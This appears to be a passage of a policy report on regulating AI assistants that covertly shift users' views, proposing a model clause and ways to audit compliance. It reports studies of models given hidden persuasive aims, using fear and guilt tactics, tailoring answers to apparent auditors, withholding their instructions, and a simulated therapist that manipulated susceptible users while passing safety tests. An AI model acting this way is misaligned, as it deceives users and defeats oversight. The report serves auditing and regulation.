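In 2016 Balkin proposed that companies holding people's data should owe them duties like those of a doctor or lawyer. TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* supports extending the idea to AI companies. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws on the privacy work of Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, who call loyalty "the antidote to opportunism". For an assistant, opportunism could mean using a user's confidences to create personalised marketing.

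Lange argues that a company takes on such a duty through the way it designs its assistant. If the assistant seems attentive and on the user's side, the company has invited the user to rely on it, whatever the terms of service say. A general assistant that someone has used for months and trusted with personal details would qualify. Lange would impose duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour, which together cover training for engagement, monitoring for harm across users, and how the company changes the assistant. The duty to monitor could cover unintended influence that a ban on hidden aims would not.

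The proposal from Genasci Smith and colleagues is narrower. It applies only when an AI agent acts on a user's behalf and within the task the user has delegated, starting in fields such as health and finance. Under it, the company would owe the woman loyalty when its assistant moved her savings, but probably not when it discussed basic income with her.

Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to this idea in 2019, arguing that a company can't be loyal to its users if its profits depend on exploiting them, because its directors also owe loyalty to shareholders. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that health and finance companies already balance duties to patients and clients against duties to shareholders. Marks notes that Balkin's original proposal never took hold in law, but doesn't blame fiduciary thinking itself.

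It is also hard to be loyal to someone whose values are changing, since the woman would want different advice in December than in January. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) takes a more manageable meaning of loyalty from existing law, which forbids a fiduciary to profit at someone's expense without that person's consent. A regulator could then ask whether the company gained from her new outlook, and would not have to decide which outlook was better for her.

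Users could rarely enforce such a duty themselves. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that users usually can't see a breach and would typically win little compensation for it, so a public regulator would have to do most of the enforcement.

### Memory, accuracy and outside access

Switching off memory would stop old complaints from shaping new advice, but the assistant would also forget the parent's diagnosis. As a compromise, SB 1119 lets 16- and 17-year-olds return to a stored conversation if the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile. Memory can be on by default for them only with safeguards, such as controls that stop it from reinforcing earlier conversations on risky topics. The draft federal bill would forbid providers to use an inferred personality classification beyond what a user's express request needs. Adults could benefit from both rules. But as Lange observes,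 changing such settings doesn't protect users from choices the developer makes for its own reasons.

A duty to be accurate has better experimental support, since instructing GPT-4o to be truthful made it much less able to promote conspiracy theories. But such a duty would still allow an assistant to mention only the successful trials of a basic income.

Giving outsiders access to information supports the other duties. SB 1119 requires independent audits but keeps the reports confidential, which protects trade secrets but stops parents from comparing products. The version of the bill before the committee in July directed the attorney general to give qualified researchers anonymised audit data. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) argues that laws should close the information gap between companies and independent researchers, because companies have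 not shown enough commitment to confirming safety voluntarily.

### Objections to any such rule

A rule against persuasion could prohibit useful persuasion. People pay coaches to get them to exercise or study, and may want the same from an assistant. A rule against hiding aims and exploiting weaknesses would allow these services, because their users know what they have agreed to. It would prohibit a health ministry from secretly having assistants argue for vaccination. The ministry could reasonably object that lives are at stake, but it could also make the argument openly under its own name.

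Some critics would say that the rule assumes a neutral assistant, which doesn't exist because choosing what counts as balanced is already a value judgement. This is a good objection to a duty of neutrality, but a weaker one to a duty of disclosure, which would let a company run a libertarian or socialist assistant as long as users knew.

A regulator that enforces accuracy on disputed questions would also have to decide which answers are true, and a government could use that power against its critics. This danger is smaller if the regulator checks only whether a company hid an instruction, which it can do without taking a position on basic income. The law could limit enforcement of accuracy to invented evidence, such as a trial that never took place, and claims the company knew were false.

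In the United States, the rule would also have to survive a free speech challenge. The California committee's analysis discusses *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court generally affirmed that the First Amendment protects social media companies' editorial decisions, even when algorithms carry them out. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that protection may weaken as an AI system makes more of the choices itself. Quoting the law professor Cass Sunstein, the committee's staff take the view that AI "operating on its own" can be stopped. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh and colleagues caution that a model's output may carry people's ideas when they carefully craft it to express their own views. A disclosure requirement is therefore the safer choice for deliberate messages.

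### A model clause

For the year-long case, a clause might read:

1. An organisation that offers an AI assistant to the public must not instruct or train it to change users' opinions or priorities on a subject unless the assistant tells each user, when the subject comes up, what the aim is and who asked for it.
2. The organisation must take reasonable measures to stop the assistant from exploiting a user's fear, grief or dependence to move her towards an opinion, priority or choice. This applies whether she disclosed the weakness or the system inferred it.
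3. A developer that trains a model on users' approval or continued use must test it for unwarranted agreement, including over long series of conversations, and correct what it finds before release.
4. Each organisation answers for what it controls. Anyone who pays for a breach of paragraph 1 shares liability for it.
5. A regulator may rely on a pattern of replies and need not prove that any user changed her mind. A user who claims damages must prove harm.

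Paragraph 1 covers the secret instruction about basic income, even if every sentence it produces is accurate. Paragraph 2 covers the remark made at one in the morning about job losses. If user feedback taught the model to agree that promotion isn't worth having, paragraph 3 requires the developer to find and correct the habit.

The clause would wrongly cover a charity that runs an assistant for people in abusive relationships. The charity instructs it to help callers gradually recognise controlling behaviour, because many stop calling if they are told to leave straight away. A volunteer on a telephone helpline can do the same without announcing it. Under paragraph 1, the assistant would have to display a notice that the charity wants to change how the caller sees her partner, and the partner might read it. An exemption for charities would solve this but would also exempt a charity that campaigns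 for a basic income.

The clause would miss one version of the year-long case. Suppose the woman mentions work mostly on bad days. The assistant sympathises, never flatters her and never claims that promotion is worthless, but its memory fills with complaints. When she asks in the autumn whether to apply for a better job, it advises her not to, which fits everything she has told it. A friend who had also seen her on good days might have told her to apply. Yet nobody gave the assistant an aim, it exploited no weakness, and it would pass a test for unwarranted agreement.

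## How to test whether a system complies

If the model clause became law, auditors would have to check assistants like the woman's against it. They would need separate tests for whether an assistant can shift people's views when told to, whether it tries to when nobody has asked, and whether its users' views actually change. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, one open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 SD and eight weeks of covert remarks moved it by 0.034 SD, so a test of ability alone would have greatly overstated the effect on users. A persuasive model may also never try to persuade anyone. And a sycophantic model can make users surer of a false belief just by agreeing with them, without any persuasive skill.

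| Question | How to test it | What a reassuring answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can the assistant shift people when told to? | Give it a persuasive instruction and compare its users with a control group | Whether it harms users by agreeing with them |
| Does it try unprompted? | Look for manipulative replies in conversations where nobody asked for persuasion | How it behaves on other subjects and with other users |
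| Do its users change? | Give randomly chosen users a different version and compare the groups weeks later | Harm to a few people, and changes nobody measured |

One test of whether a model tries to manipulate people doesn't establish how it will behave on other tasks. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that rankings of models by how much they manipulate did not carry over from one task to another. In *CogManip* (2026), a much larger study, an AI judge scored 13 models on 1,000 scenarios each. More capable models tended to manipulate more, though GPT-5.4 was an exception. Auditors who want to know how an assistant discusses basic income still have to test it on that subject.

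### Google DeepMind's evaluation

Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3 Pro cover both ability and inclination. Akbulut and colleagues call the model's success in changing people its efficacy, and the frequency of its manipulative tactics its propensity. Their nine studies covered public policy, finance and health, each in Britain (3,590 people), the United States (3,749) and India (2,762). Every study followed the same steps:

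1. Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated a policy, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with a yearly cash payment, or divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements.
2. About a third of them discussed the subject with a Gemini that had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a Gemini that had a hidden goal but no instructions about tactics, and that the researchers had told not to deceive anyone. The rest read cards that favoured one side.
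3. Participants gave their view again.
4. They decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition, investing a small bonus or giving up part of the bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the funds and supplements, and explained this afterwards.

The clearest measure of efficacy is how many people changed sides. These figures cover participants who at first disagreed with the cards or with Gemini's goal:

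| Subject | After reading the cards | After talking to Gemini with only a goal | After talking to Gemini with manipulative instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Gemini was far more effective than the cards on finance but not reliably more effective on health. This may be partly because the health cards imitated reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive. Because all the cards were one-sided, the comparison shows how much more effect Gemini had than slanted reading material, not its whole effect. Behaviour changed less than opinion. About 40% of people who had talked to Gemini about a policy signed the petition, compared with 34% of those who had read cards, but there was no clear difference in donations.

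To measure propensity, the researchers used another language model to check the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It flagged at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when Gemini was told to manipulate and 8.8% when it was given only a goal. Despite this difference, Gemini changed hardly any more minds about policy when told to manipulate. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, but Gemini may have used these appeals mostly on people who were already resisting, so this doesn't prove that they backfire.

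Even the 8.8% doesn't show how often Gemini manipulates people unprompted, because the researchers had given it a side to argue. The nearest figure is from conversations with simulated users in which Gemini was told only to help the user reach a decision, where 1.9% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic. But Gemini used such tactics more often with simulated users than with real people, reaching 64.5% of replies when it was instructed to manipulate. Auditors can use simulated users to find problems cheaply, but not to estimate how often real users will encounter them.

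The AI judge is also much less accurate on difficult examples. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on difficult ones, and on a small sample of the difficult ones, experts agreed with it only slightly more than chance would predict. An auditor could rely on it to detect a large rise in threats and guilt-tripping, but a fine based on borderline replies would need human review.

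Results also differed clearly between participants in India and those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company can't test an assistant in London and assume the results apply in Delhi. The studies used short written conversations and did not cover companionship, mental health or heavy personalisation, which matter most in the year-long case. Still, Google DeepMind has published its test materials, so outsiders can try the method on other companies' models.

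### Manipulative words and changed minds

Scanning transcripts for manipulative passages is much cheaper than recruiting thousands of people, and regulators might hope to use the number of passages to measure an assistant's influence. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested this measure in *The Hidden Puppet Master* with 1,035 people in Britain and the United States. Each participant asked GPT-4o an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The model had a harmful hidden aim for some participants, a benign hidden aim for others, and no hidden aim for the rest.

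The researchers then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, which produced nine scores for each conversation. Eight of the scores had almost no correlation with how far the person's belief had moved. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.137, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation in belief change (0.137 squared).

Language models did better when Shen and colleagues gave them the transcript and the first rating and asked them to predict the second. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. The best predictions were still off by about 14 points on average, compared with about 16 for guessing that nobody would change. Adding the person's demographic details and personality scores made no consistent difference.

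The detectors may have failed partly because they had to match small random differences between two ratings, which can't be predicted from a transcript. The study also measured belief only immediately after the conversation. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to treat a detector's score as a measure of harm. Shen and colleagues point out that the detectors may still find manipulative language, as intended. That is useful under a rule that forbids such language, and it can help users directly, as the interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* did by pointing out tactics during the conversation.

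### Ranking models by persuasive power

An auditor has to measure a model's effect on people to know what an operator could achieve with it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) did this for seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, with 19,145 participants. The models argued about raising the US minimum wage to $15 an hour, or about letting immigrants who are in the country illegally pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents.

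In the first of two experiments, a conversation about tuition raised support by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 points for a video of a human advocate. The comparison favours the models somewhat, because the video lasted a minute at most, while the typical conversation contained more than 600 words from the AI. The second experiment tested newer models with two different instructions:

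| Model | Shift when told simply to persuade | Shift when told to persuade with information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 points | 20 points |
| GPT-5 | 20 points | 11 points |
| Gemini 3 | 16 points | 14 points |
| Grok 4 | 10 points | 14 points |

Averaged over both instructions, Claude was the most persuasive and Grok the least. But GPT-5 ranked first with the simple instruction and last with the information instruction, so an auditor who used only one would have got a very different result depending on which they chose. The margins of error are wide, at 5 to 11 points, though OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.1 also became less persuasive with the information instruction in the larger first experiment. A fair benchmark therefore needs several instructions, ideally including the best one a determined operator could devise.

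Chen and colleagues also recorded whether the models agreed to persuade people at all. In the second experiment, the only refusal was in one conversation with Claude. This is good evidence of what operators can order models to do, but it doesn't show what the models do unasked. All seven models date from 2025, so a regulator would have to repeat such a benchmark as new models come out.

### Asking the same questions again

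If an operator secretly changes an assistant's instructions, its answers should change too. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) describes a way to detect this from outside. Auditors ask the assistant a fixed set of questions several times, save the answers, and ask the same questions again later. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages each batch, and measures the distance between the two averages. It then shuffles the answers between the batches many times, measuring the distance again after each shuffle. If the real batches are further apart than nearly all the shuffled ones, something has probably changed.

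In 95% to 100% of cases, the method correctly identified whether the researchers had added a religious or political bias. It worked even when they told the model to hide its belief in a conspiracy theory and asked only general political questions. It also detected a conservative Christian slant that they added to the long system prompt xAI had published for Grok 4. However, a spelling mistake in the prompt can trigger it, and it doesn't show which way the answers moved. With the usual 5% threshold, an auditor who tested an unchanged assistant every week would expect two or three false alarms a year. Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to system prompts, so nobody knows how well the method would detect a slant from training.

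Auditors have to start early because they can't go back and question last month's version of an assistant. For this reason, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election (2025)* repeated a fixed set of questions throughout the campaign. Fixed questions also keep auditors from hunting for one outrageous answer. But a test that measures only change will miss a slant that an assistant has had since its launch.

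The answers also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) draws on 30,990 answers to political questions from six models. When the models had no information about the person asking, their answers to the 500 most partisan survey questions were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' in 70% to 77% of cases. When the person claimed to be a conservative Republican, this fell to between 14% and 43%. When the researchers asked the models who was probably posing such questions, 94% of replies named a researcher, a pollster or an academic.

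An audit with a blank account may therefore measure how an assistant talks to auditors. Auditors should set up accounts with different politics, jobs and worries, fill each account's memory with ordinary conversations, and phrase questions as users would. They should also analyze the results for each kind of user separately. The covert assistant in the eight-week experiment argued against each user's view, so its arguments could have looked roughly balanced when averaged over all users.

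### Using real conversations and company records

Invented questions may miss the moments when an assistant inserts an opinion. With users' consent, auditors can resend messages from real conversations to the assistant with and without a suspect instruction, or with its memory on and off. Velez and colleagues did this while preparing the eight-week experiment. In 100 replayed openings, the assistant brought up basic income 30% of the time when instructed to support the policy and 23% when instructed to oppose it. In live use, the gap between the two instructions was wider, and the assistant mentioned the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations.

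Replay can therefore show that an instruction changes the answers, but it can't reliably show how often users will see the change. It also becomes less realistic with every turn, because the woman might have written something else if the assistant's first reply had been different.

Auditors with legal powers can avoid some of this investigation by reading the system prompt. They shouldn't rely on asking the assistant about it, since the main model in the eight-week experiment did not reveal its instructions when the researchers tested it. A company may also assemble a different prompt for each user, so auditors need the text that reached the model, including anything added from memory. They should also ask what training rewarded, how much weight it gave to users' approval, and what the developer's sycophancy tests found before release. Such documents can prove a breach of the clause's first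 paragraph without an experiment, but they can't show how the assistant affected its users.

A randomized trial deals with that directly. The company randomly assigns consenting users to either the normal assistant or a version without the suspect feature, such as training on thumbs-up ratings, and asks both groups about their beliefs and priorities before and after. Unlike the comparison in the eight-week experiment, the trial could detect influence that nobody intended, but it needs a large number of people.

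### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually want a trial to have 80% power, meaning that it will detect a real effect four times out of five. They also accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect that doesn't exist. With two equal groups, those choices give a simple formula:

people in each group ≈ 15.7 ÷ (effect in SD)²

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two error rates. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

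| What the auditor wants to detect | Calculation | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| One open conversation, 0.36 SD | 15.7 ÷ 0.1296 | About 121 |
| Eight weeks of covert remarks, 0.034 SD | 15.7 ÷ 0.001156 | About 13,600 |
| The same covert effect, when earlier answers explain 80% of the variation | 13,600 × 0.2 | About 2,700 |

Earlier answers help because people's opinions in September mostly resemble their opinions in July. The July answers predict 80% of the variation in the September answers, so researchers have to look for the effect only in the remaining 20%. The precision of the eight-week experiment is consistent with that figure. Even so, with 2,566 people in the final survey, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 SD or more, so detecting one of 0.034 SD took some luck.

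A small regulator could easily run the test with 121 people in each group, but it measures only what the assistant can do when told to persuade. If the regulator used the same 242 people to look for the covert effect, it would have about a 6% chance of finding it, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm. A company could then truthfully announce that an official trial had found no significant effect.

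A trial that could detect the covert effect would need about 5,400 people to complete it. In the eight-week experiment, 81% of participants answered the final survey, so the regulator would have to start with nearly 6,700. Velez and colleagues sent 4.97 million invitations to get 3,160 participants, and at that rate the regulator would need to send more than ten million. Paying participants alone could cost about $270,000 at the eight-week experiment's rates of $4 a week and $10 for the final survey. The regulator would also have to build an assistant that people wanted to use.

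Large companies already have the assistants and users that such trials need, so it makes more sense for the law to require them to run the trials, with the regulator choosing the questions and an independent body analysing the data. The regulator can spend its own money on repeated questions, replay and inspection. These are enough to prove a breach if the rule doesn't require proof that anyone changed her mind.

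### Harm confined to a few users

Even a trial large enough to measure a tiny average effect can miss rare but serious harm. Suppose an assistant badly harms one user in 1,000. A group of 121 users has an 89% chance of including none of the people harmed. A group of 2,700 would probably include two or three, but auditors couldn't tell whether they would have been harmed without the assistant. If one person in 1,000 developed a delusion without the assistant and two in 1,000 developed one with it, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to detect the difference reliably.

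Auditors can detect more by examining individual changes in belief as well as the average. In Shen's experiment, the typical change was close to zero, but individual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points on the 100-point scale. Trial reports should therefore include the number of people in each group who moved by, for example, 40 points or more, and separate results for the heaviest users.

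Auditors can also test the assistant with invented users who seem lonely, gullible or grandiose. Williams's simulated therapist learned to manipulate a few susceptible users, and standard safety tests missed it. Auditors will need access to the company's conversation records to find harm that is too rare for any trial to detect, along with a place where users and their families can report what happened. A complaint can lead auditors to one person's whole history with an assistant, which a random sample of single conversations would almost certainly miss.
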